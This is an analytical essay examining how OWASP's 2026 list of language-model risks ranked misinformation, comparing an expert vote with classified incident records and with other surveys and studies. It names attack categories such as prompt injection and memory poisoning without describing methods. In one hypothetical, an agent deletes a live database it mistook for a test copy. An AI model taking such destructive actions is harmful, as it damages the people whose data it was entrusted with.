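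This kind of correction depends on accurate estimates of precision and recall. Lambros and Wilson checked precision by hand for records from the vulnerability databases but not for those from AIAAIC. For AIAAIC they used an uninformative prior, a starting assumption that expresses almost no knowledge of the true value. One common version treats every precision from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under that version, the middle 90% of possibilities runs from 0.05 to 0.95, so the estimate from a given set of labels could vary 19-fold from uncertainty about precision alone.

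### The 1% recall assumption

Recall is a bigger problem. For 16 of the 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson assume that recall in the AIAAIC data is about 1%. This makes each AIAAIC record in those categories count for a great deal, as an invented example shows:

| | Vulnerability databases | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Records labelled as misinformation | 300 | 40 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0.01 |
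| Estimated true number | 300 | 2,000 |

In this example, AIAAIC accounts for 12% of the labels but 87% of the combined estimate. If recall were 0.5 in both sources, the combined estimate would be 340 instead of 2,300.

The assumption can affect the ranking because the categories draw on the two sources in different proportions, and four categories have a different recall. Multiplying every estimate by 100 would leave the order unchanged, but the assumption doesn't apply equally to every category. It favours any of the 16 categories that appear often in AIAAIC over risks that appear mainly in vulnerability databases, such as flaws in the software supply chain.

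The 1% is also hard to interpret as the share of relevant records that the classifier finds. If it had correctly found four AIAAIC records in a category, and those were 1% of the total, the category would have to contain 400 records, but the labelled AIAAIC data contain only 342 records of all kinds. The figure might make more sense as a guess about the share of real events that AIAAIC records. Most false answers certainly go unrecorded, but so do many software flaws, and a fair comparison would need estimates of both.

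The meaning of misinformation's second place therefore depends on whether it is one of the 16. If it is, the assumed recall of 1%, which nobody has measured, may have produced most of its estimated total. A recall of 10% would cut the AIAAIC part of the estimate by nine tenths. If misinformation is one of the other four, the result is considerably stronger, because it reached second place even though the assumption inflated the estimates for the 16.

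The published ranks don't show which case applies, although the study's public code should. One clue for the weaker case is that misinformation's rank has fairly little uncertainty, even though the precision of its AIAAIC labels is almost unknown. A very large multiplier would explain this, because it could keep the estimate high even if most of the labels were wrong. For example, with 40 labelled records, a recall of 1% and a precision of 5%, the estimate would still be 200. But a large number of vulnerability database records filed under misinformation could have the same effect.

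### The results

For five of the 20 categories, the rank based on expert votes and the rank based on incident records usually fall in different thirds of the ranking. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and the last column is a weighted average in which the vote counts for three quarters.

| Category | Rank by vote | Rank by incidents | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | 3.75 |
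| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | 7 |
| Exploitation of tool interfaces | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | 9.25 |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | 10.25 |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | 14.75 |

Prompt injection uses text to make a model misbehave, and memory poisoning plants that kind of text where an agent will read it in later sessions. The tool interfaces in the third category use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software.

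The incident records give only a rough rank for the three categories that the voters ranked highest here. Prompt injection could be anywhere from 4th to 18th by incidents, and the other two anywhere from 6th to last. For misinformation, the intervals by vote and by incidents are both fairly narrow, and its lowest plausible rank by incidents is four places above its highest plausible rank by vote.

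Lambros and Wilson put the probability that the two rankings disagree about misinformation at 99%, which is unsurprising given the intervals. But the figure holds only if the statistical model's assumptions are right, and it does not account for people understanding the label "misinformation" differently.

The overall weighted kappa between the two rankings is 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so agreement could be anywhere from slightly worse than chance to moderate. The interval is wide partly because the calculation covers only 17 categories. The other three (data and model poisoning, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and unbounded consumption) have evidence from only one kind of source, so Lambros and Wilson could not cross-check recall for them.

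A low kappa for the whole list does not show how closely the two rankings agree on misinformation in particular. They agree well on some risks. Disclosure of sensitive information is near the top of both, and three of the new candidates are near the bottom of both.

### Combining the votes with the records

To combine the rankings, Lambros and Wilson converted the votes and the incident estimates into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each value lies above or below the average. They multiplied the vote score by 0.75 and the incident score by 0.25 and added them. For example, a risk half a standard deviation below average in the vote and two above average in the records would score 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 2 = 0.125, slightly above average. Repeating this for all 16,000 draws gave a range of final positions for each risk. For the three categories with evidence from only one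 kind of source, they used the vote alone.

The weights were a choice, not an estimate of how reliable each ranking is. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders chose them because the list is meant to express a consensus and one noisy year of data should not be able to overrule it. They considered a quarter weight for the incident data enough to move an entry by a tier when the votes and the data are far apart.

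The ten risks fell into three tiers. Prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information made up the top tier. The middle tier contained excessive agency (giving an AI system more freedom to act than it needs), supply chain flaws, and data and model poisoning. Misinformation was in the lowest tier with four others, even though it had the widest gap between votes and records. It reached the top five in fewer than 5% of draws.

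Unbounded consumption, in which an application uses excessive computing power or money, leads that tier. Lambros and Wilson do not defend any order among the remaining four, because their intervals overlap too much. OWASP's published list does number them:

| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
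| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Misinformation overtook the other three risks in this table, but unbounded consumption overtook it by climbing from tenth to sixth, so misinformation rose two places overall. The analysis cannot reliably separate misinformation from any of the three risks it overtook. Its position in 2026 could be anywhere from seventh to tenth, a range that includes its old place. The evidence therefore does not show that misinformation moved, although Infosecurity Magazine called it a "significant mover".

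It is also unclear whether the incident data caused the rise. The 20 candidates were the ten existing entries and ten others. The published list kept only the existing entries, some with a wider scope, so a rank of seventh out of ten isn't directly comparable with 13th out of 20.

A rough calculation suggests that the incident data raised misinformation by at most three places, and possibly by none. Seven candidates ranked below misinformation in the vote. One was weaponised abuse, and three more were probably the new candidates that Lambros and Wilson place near the bottom of both rankings. That leaves at most three existing entries below misinformation. On the votes alone, before any candidates were merged, it would therefore have ranked between seventh and tenth among the existing entries.

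### Deepfakes and overlapping categories

Lambros and Wilson attribute much of misinformation's high rank to the large number of AIAAIC records about deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. Many of these records fit OWASP's definition poorly, because it covers only the output of language models, and cloned voices and fake videos often come from other kinds of systems.

Such records can also belong to two other candidates, weaponised LLM abuse (people using AI as a weapon) and cross-modal safety bypass (attacks through images, video or sound). Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation, which fits all three categories because it is misleading, hostile and visual. A classifier that must choose one label inflates the count for whichever category it tends to assign and lowers the counts for the other two.

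These choices would matter more if the corrections were large. With a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1%, moving 20 AIAAIC records from misinformation to weaponised abuse would shift 1,000 estimated events. The model can't correct for this, because precision and recall depend on each record having a right answer, and the human reviewer also found these categories hard to separate.

The overlap between misinformation and weaponised abuse casts more doubt on misinformation's exact rank than on the general disagreement between the vote and the records. Both categories rank much higher in the records than in the vote, so moving records from one to the other would narrow one gap and widen the other. A merged category would probably still rank much higher in the records than in the vote. But that result would largely concern people using AI to deceive others, so it would be of little help to a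 company deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answers.

Deepfakes cannot explain as many of the records as Lambros and Wilson suggest. They count 863 records of weaponised abuse and attribute the large number to a broad definition that includes disinformation, synthetic media and deepfakes. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 labelled records across all categories. Even if all of them described deepfakes and were filed under weaponised abuse, the other 521 records in that category would have come from databases of software flaws and malicious packages. Some of those may describe malware that uses a language model, but few are likely to describe deepfakes.

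### Contradictory accounts of out-of-scope records

Many of the records are unrelated to language model security. Lambros and Wilson give two accounts of what happened to those records.

In one account of the classification, the models' consensus placed 2,394 records (36% of those labelled) out of scope. The study's glossary fits this account, since it describes the classifier as three language models that vote for one of the 20 categories or for "out of scope". In the other account, the classifier behind the 2026 ranking never used "out of scope" and put every record into one of the 20 categories, including the roughly 38% of hand-checked records that belonged in none of them.

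Both accounts could be true if the study used two classifiers. The published files support this: they contain one set of labels with a confidence and a reason for each record, and separate files with the three models' votes. The 2,394 would then come from the votes, and the ranking from the other labels. But then the glossary describes the wrong classifier, and a reader would have good reason to think the irrelevant records had been removed before the ranking.

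If 38% of all 6,639 records belong in no category, about 2,500 records went into the ranking under labels that do not fit them. Lambros and Wilson report that this classifier put too many records into a few popular categories, and they name misinformation as one of three. The raw count for misinformation is therefore too high, though they do not show by how much.

Their correction can deal with part of this problem. Irrelevant records filed under misinformation lower that category's precision, so multiplying by precision should remove their effect, on average. But precision has been measured only for the vulnerability databases. For the AIAAIC records, which provide much of the support for misinformation, the model uses an assumed value.

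Lambros and Wilson's examples of out-of-scope records are also misleading. They mention facial recognition that misidentifies people, hiring tools that discriminate and recommendation systems that radicalise users. These are typical AIAAIC entries, but at least 2,052 of the 2,394 records must have come from the vulnerability databases. Most of these records are probably flaws in ordinary software that matched the search because their descriptions mention AI or machine learning. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that their keywords matched such records whether or not a language model was involved.

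### What the robustness checks answer

Lambros and Wilson fixed the statistical model, the categories and the set of records for their ranking before they saw any results, and they published those choices. This is good evidence that they didn't adjust the analysis until it produced an interesting gap.

They also checked whether a better classifier would change the incident ranking. Four other language models labelled the evaluation records again, under a rule for choosing a winner that Lambros and Wilson had set in advance. A challenger had to beat the original classifier on balanced accuracy, a measure that gives rare categories as much importance as common ones, and pass a test of statistical significance. None did:

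| Classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.863 |
| Llama 405B | 0.744 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.711 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.691 |

Lambros and Wilson call the four challengers frontier models, but all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and much stronger models were available by August 2026. The comparison shows that these four were no better than the original classifier, but it does not rule out a better one.

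A poor set of challengers would also have produced no winner, so Lambros and Wilson compared the original classifier's ranking directly with the one based on the reviewer's final labels. They measured the agreement with Spearman's ρ:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of categories and d is the difference between a category's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical. The result was 0.918, and rose to 0.971 when Lambros and Wilson adjusted the hand-checked records to match the mix of categories in the whole collection. Neither the four challengers nor a combination of them did measurably better. The combination's estimated improvement was 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.032 to 0.050.

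These high correlations make it unlikely that labelling errors scrambled the whole ranking, but a single category could still be far out of place. Suppose the classifier ranked misinformation second when it belonged 12th, and the only other error was that it ranked each of the ten categories in between one place too low. Then Σd² is 10² + 10 × 1² = 110. With 20 categories, ρ would be 0.917, almost exactly what Lambros and Wilson found. The adjusted value of 0.971 leaves less room for error, but a single category could still be five places off.

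The 1,200 hand-checked records may also include few from AIAAIC. If they had the same mix of sources as the whole collection, about 62 came from there, spread over 20 categories and the irrelevant records, and the checks mostly test how well the classifier sorts software flaws. The checks also rely on the same reviewer throughout, so they cannot reveal a mistake that this person made consistently, such as counting too many deepfakes as misinformation.

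Lambros and Wilson's tests support the claim that the incident ranking does not depend much on which of the five classifiers sorted the records. They also conclude that the expert ranking is robust, because neither the other classifiers nor the comparison with the reviewer's labels changed it. This overstates what they tested, since a classifier sorts incident records and could not have changed how the 29 experts voted. Even the combined list could change only a little, because the records carry a quarter of the weight.

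The most useful additional check would be for two people to independently read the 342 AIAAIC records, with a clear rule for deepfakes, and mark each one that contains false output from a language model. At five minutes a record, this would take each person less than 30 hours. It would measure precision instead of assuming it, and show how many deepfakes the misinformation count includes. Comparing their labels with the classifier's would also show how many relevant records the classifier missed.

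Outsiders would find this harder than Lambros and Wilson would, because the published labels do not include the original databases' identifiers and the text is missing for 497 of the 6,639 records.

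## Why security practitioners rank misinformation lower than the records do

Voters ranked misinformation 13th, but it ranks second in the incident records. The published results don't include the voters' reasons. Any explanation has to be consistent with how the same people ranked other risks and how other groups treat misinformation.

The security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the records show what has caused harm. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why practitioners worry so little about something that keeps causing harm.

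### Attackers, flaws and whose job it is

Lambros and Wilson suggest that voters marked misinformation down because many of the incidents describe harm produced by an AI, with no weakness in a language model for anyone to exploit. The five risks on which the vote and the records disagree most fit this idea fairly well. The two middle columns are an interpretation of OWASP's categories:

| Risk | Needs an attacker | Exploits a flaw in the company's own software | Rank by vote |
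|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Usually | Yes | 1 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Exploitation of tool interfaces | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Misinformation | No | Sometimes | 13 |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | Yes | No | 17 |

The last row is the most informative. Voters ranked weaponised abuse below misinformation, even though it involves an attacker, such as a criminal who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails. They seem to have cared more about whether a company can address a risk by repairing its own software, which wouldn't stop that criminal. These are only five of the 20 risks, though, and a different five might have shown a weaker pattern.

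Excessive agency is third on the published list, which shows that a risk can rank high even when accidents cause much of the damage. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers harmful actions that follow unexpected or ambiguous output as well as manipulated output. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which experts' views and the records match most clearly. Unlike misinformation, it has a remedy that security teams already know how to apply, which is to remove permissions the agent doesn't need. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth similarly told ReversingLabs that a company can enforce permissions exactly, even though it can't guarantee what a model will do.

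Voters may also have attributed the worst results of misinformation to excessive agency. Suppose an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy and deletes it. This case involves both misinformation (the mistaken belief) and excessive agency (the power to delete). A voter who thinks first of the missing permission check will give the points to excessive agency and associate misinformation only with less alarming cases, such as wrong answers about refunds.

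Those less alarming cases mostly cost other departments money. A dispute like the one over Air Canada's chatbot goes to customer service and then to the lawyers, and the security team may never hear of it. The false reports that overwhelmed curl's security team are an exception. An easy way to test this explanation would be to have lawyers and customer-service managers score the same 20 risks. If the explanation is right, they would rank misinformation well above 13th.

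### Recent news and last year's list

Lambros and Wilson also warn that voters may favour whatever they have read about recently or stay close to last year's list. Misinformation's ranking fits the second possibility, since it was ninth of ten in 2025 and somewhere between seventh and tenth among the same ten entries in the new vote.

Other risks don't fit the explanation that voters merely repeated last year's answers. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, and its new position is based only on the vote. Voters also ranked memory poisoning fourth and tool interface exploitation seventh, though neither had its own entry on the 2025 list.

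Recent news is a better explanation for those two newcomers, because companies had started to give agents memory and tools. It is less clear why recent news would keep misinformation's rank low. Invented court citations and false chatbot answers were in the news too, though perhaps so often that they no longer stood out. Because news coverage could explain either a high rank or a low one, its effect is hard to test afterwards.

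Invicti argues more specifically that many teams still judge misinformation by how companies used to use language models, when a wrong answer went no further than a chat window. This explanation doesn't fit the vote well, because the same people put two other risks of agents in their top seven and so evidently had agents in mind. The records don't support it either. Misinformation ranks high in them largely because of deepfakes and disinformation, and those cases are little evidence of how often agents turn false statements into harmful actions.

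### Threats that leave few records

Part of the gap may come from the incident ranking. OWASP's list, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, explains why the records contain few prompt injection incidents: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

In a hypothetical example, attackers try prompt injection on a company 1,000 times in a year, and its defences stop all but ten attempts. The company's chatbot also gives 100 false answers that could do harm, and customers or staff catch 40 of them, so the other 60 do harm. If every harmful event became public, the records would show six times as much misinformation as prompt injection. They would not show the 990 failed attacks or what would happen if the company cut its security budget.

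Ranks are relative, so missing records of one risk can push others up. This effect is limited, however. If complete records moved prompt injection, memory poisoning and the exploitation of tool interfaces from below misinformation to above it, misinformation would drop from second to fifth. That would account for only three of the 11 places between the two rankings. To account for the rest, the records would have to understate eight more risks by enough to place them wrongly below misinformation.

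Strong defences could also explain only one of those three, prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson say the other two lack records because they are new. Even for prompt injection, the count would be low if something else, such as a lack of interest, made attackers succeed less often than voters fear. Companies' logs of blocked attempts could distinguish between the two explanations.

People also defend themselves against misinformation. A lawyer who looks up every citation and deletes an invented case leaves no public record, and neither does a filter that blocks an attack. The defence effect therefore lowers the counts of both misinformation and attacks, and nobody knows which it lowers more.

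### Frequency and severity

OWASP's survey asked respondents to score how important each risk is, which depends on how bad an event would be as well as how often it happens. The incident ranking reflects only how often. These invented figures for one company show how far the two can diverge:

| | False answers to customers | Theft of the customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events per year | 200 | 0.05 (one in 20 years) |
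| Average cost of an event | $500 | $10 million |
| Expected cost per year | $100,000 | $500,000 |

False answers are 4,000 times as frequent as thefts but cost a fifth as much in total. A manager can therefore be right to rank theft first, even though a database of incidents would rank false answers far higher.

The vote did not measure how often respondents think failures happen. A respondent could believe that false answers occur every day and still give them a low score. OWASP overlooks this in its 2026 list. In a passage that Invicti quotes, it writes of wrong answers that turn into wrong actions, "the record says that failure lands more often than the vote assumes".

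The voters may still have been wrong. Suppose that one false answer in 2,000 leads an agent to destroy data worth $10 million. With 200 false answers a year, the company can expect one such loss every ten years, which adds $1 million to the annual cost. Misinformation is then more than twice as expensive as theft, and the manager who looked only at typical refund disputes has ranked the two in the wrong order.

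Real losses vary even more, from Air Canada's C$812 to the fall in Alphabet's market value after Bard's mistake, yet each would count as one record. To find out whether voters underrate misinformation, OWASP would have to ask them to estimate frequency and cost separately, then compare both estimates with evidence. It has imperfect evidence on frequency and almost none on cost.

### What developers write about their models

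If security practitioners ranked misinformation low because of the work they do, we would expect people in other jobs to treat it differently. We can partly check this with Rao and colleagues' August 2025 study of model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model is for and how it can fail.

They downloaded 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 54,448 of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template's placeholder text in place. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. GPT-4o extracted the mentions and sorted them into MIT's seven domains. Rao and colleagues compared the result with the 967 risks that MIT had collected from researchers and with the 869 incidents then in the AI Incident Database:

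| MIT domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook misinformation. For developers, the evidence is a gap of three percentage points, or about 26 of the 869 incidents. Labelling errors could produce a gap of that size. GPT-4o labelled 26 risks on the researchers' list as misinformation when the human coders disagreed, and those risks made up 2.7% of the list. A similar error rate in the incidents alone would account for nearly all of the developers' gap, though GPT-4o may have made the same error with the model cards.

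The gap could also be larger than it looks. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while the incidents include car crashes and accidents with warehouse robots. One would expect developers who mostly build language models to mention misinformation more often than it appears among AI incidents of all kinds.

The gap is wider for the researchers, but human coders labelled their list. If GPT-4o had labelled it, the 26 extra risks could have raised misinformation's share from 6% to almost 9%. Another 4% of the researchers' risks concern overreliance and unsafe use, so the 6% understates how much attention researchers give to people acting on false answers.

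Copying is a more serious problem for the developers' figure. In a related paper, *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) report that 96% of the cards with risk sections had copied them from a set of 2,672 cards. A developer who adapts a popular model may keep its card. The 10% therefore reflects how often people reused certain warnings and doesn't measure how many developers thought about misinformation. Some warnings are also too vague to be much use, such as one that the model "makes mistakes".

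To follow changes over time, Rao and colleagues removed the duplicates and compared the catalogue of distinct risks with an earlier one based on cards up to October 2022. Misinformation's share had fallen to a third of its earlier level. The paper describes the number of misinformation risks as having fallen too, but it had roughly doubled, because the catalogue had grown from 474 risks to 2,863. The smaller share therefore doesn't show that developers lost interest in false output as chatbots became popular.

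Other subjects grew faster. The share for malicious use quadrupled and the share for privacy and security rose sixfold. Rao and colleagues link these increases to the spread of models that handle images and sound as well as text. These figures are for developers in mid-2024, before agents were common.

We can't compare the three-point gap between these percentages with the 11-place gap in rank, because the percentages don't measure how important people think each risk is. Still, developers' warnings are much closer to the incident records on misinformation than on malicious use, where the gap is 18 points. The study gives little reason to think that developers neglect false output in particular.

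### What companies tell investors

In a November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the investor filings of companies that had provided or used the AI system. Lawyers usually help to write these filings. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. The study counts a type of risk as disclosed if at least one of the companies involved mentioned it in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

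| Risk type | Incidents | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures (false output, security vulnerabilities, lack of robustness) | 796 | 67% |
| False or misleading information alone | About 170 | 58–70% |
| Social system harms | 169 | 2% |
| Damage to the information ecosystem alone | 65 | 0% |
| Disinformation and surveillance alone | 64 | 3% |

The figure for false output is a range because the study groups it with five other types and reports that companies failed to disclose between 30% and 42% of incidents, depending on the type. The study lists false output second of the six, security vulnerabilities fifth, and fraud last, at 42%. If that order runs from most to least disclosed, companies disclosed false output at least as often as the average system failure, which narrows its disclosure rate to about 67% to 70%.

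On that reading, companies warn investors about false output at least as consistently as they warn about attacks on their AI systems. This supports the idea that security teams consider misinformation less important than legal departments do.

However, the warnings are often vague. One sentence in Alphabet's annual report lists "inaccuracies" among the possible problems of AI, and it counts as disclosure of false answers from any Google product. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as disclosure of its Bing chatbot's hallucinations. In a check of 94 incidents, two AI coders each found that the matching passage described the right kind of harm in 89, but nearly half of those passages were general statements like these. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise a warning to refer to what had happened.

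Companies also seem to have based their warnings more on the technology around them than on their own mistakes. Microsoft warned about false output in August 2018, but by the end of 2022 no more than 5% of the companies did. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release, and only 6% came within a year after a similar incident at the same company. If firms with legal duties and large compliance departments respond to general attention, 29 volunteers answering a survey may well do the same.

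The difference between false output and social harm is harder to dismiss. Someone who loses money because of a chatbot's answer can sue the company that runs it, but no single reader has much of a claim when thousands of fake articles make it harder for the public to know what to believe. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies include a harm in their filings once it threatens to cost them money, and leave out harms that fall on everyone else.

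They tested two simpler explanations. The first was that companies that disclose many risks match many incidents by luck. Shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year showed that companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance by chance, but they actually disclosed 1%. The second was that a few large companies accounted for the result, but among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, the gap in advance disclosure was still 52 percentage points.

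The zero for the information ecosystem depends partly on how finely the categories are divided. MIT puts the information ecosystem in the same domain as false output, so if a warning about any harm in a domain counted for the whole domain, a sentence about inaccurate chatbots would also count for the information ecosystem. The share of undisclosed social system harms would then drop from 98% to 58%, still well above the 33% for system failures.

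Some results fit the argument about cost less well. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72, even when their systems had injured workers or failed customers. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident may be too small to matter to investors in such large companies. They didn't measure what the incidents cost, so they can't rule out that some companies left expensive risks out of their disclosures.

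### Groups that rank misinformation high

Business and political leaders rank misinformation much higher than security practitioners do. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "misinformation and disinformation" second among global risks for the next two years and cyber insecurity sixth. The World Economic Forum says more than 1,300 people contributed to the survey, which covers 33 risks. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first in the previous edition, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*.

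The World Economic Forum's survey asked respondents to estimate each risk's "likely impact (severity)", not its frequency, and misinformation still came near the top. Attention to severity therefore can't by itself explain a low rank. The rank depends on whose losses people have in mind. A security practitioner thinks of damage to a company's systems, while a respondent to the Forum's survey is more likely to think of elections or public health.

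The World Economic Forum's category is also far wider than OWASP's. It includes propaganda and rumours that involve no AI, and the survey lists "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a separate risk, so we can't tell how much of the concern is about language models. The ranking also depends on the question. When the Forum asked for the single top risk of 2026, 7% of respondents chose misinformation and disinformation, which put it fifth, and 3% chose cyber insecurity. Over ten years, misinformation and disinformation ranks fourth and cyber insecurity eighth.

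Surveys of firms are closer to OWASP's subject. In *The State of AI in 2025*, a survey of nearly 2,000 people that the consulting firm McKinsey published in November 2025, nearly a third of respondents said that their organisation had suffered negative consequences from inaccurate AI output. This evidence doesn't depend on journalists or on the AIAAIC records, and it suggests that companies often run into false output. However, "inaccurate" can also describe a poor sales forecast from a system that isn't a language model. A negative consequence may also be no more than an afternoon of rework, so the survey doesn't show how serious the harm is.

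### Are fears of AI misinformation overblown?

Some researchers think the alarm about AI and misinformation is mistaken. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case for this view in an October 2023 article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They responded to three common fears about generative AI.

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that false content was already plentiful and that most people see little of it. A small group of people with strong views consume most of it, because they look for it. If demand limits how much false content people consume, the flood of AI falsehoods that some fear would make little difference.

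The three researchers also question the concern that AI will make falsehoods more convincing. They point out that propagandists could already write fluent articles and edit photographs, but many don't bother because a real picture with a false caption often works well enough. AI can also help reliable publishers improve their work.

The last fear is that AI will tailor falsehoods to each reader. A tailored message still requires good data about the reader and a way to get the reader's attention, and a language model provides neither. Earlier research on targeted political advertising also found only modest effects.

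Later experiments have challenged this last reply most directly. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates in which one side did better. In experiments with almost 77,000 people and 19 language models, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring arguments to each person made little difference, while training a model to persuade and instructing it to use plenty of facts helped much more. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

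These results weaken the claim that AI adds nothing new to persuasion. They don't settle whether AI persuasion matters outside the laboratory, because the researchers paid people to take part in the conversations, whereas a propagandist has to attract an audience. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay argued that generative AI had not had the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted.

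If that is right, security practitioners have a better case for ranking misinformation low than the incident records suggest, because a deepfake can be embarrassing enough to be recorded in an incident database without changing anyone's vote.

The argument about demand doesn't apply to ordinary errors. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares to learn the rule, not to confirm a strong opinion. When people ask a chatbot practical questions, the demand already exists, so each additional false answer reaches someone who wanted accurate information.
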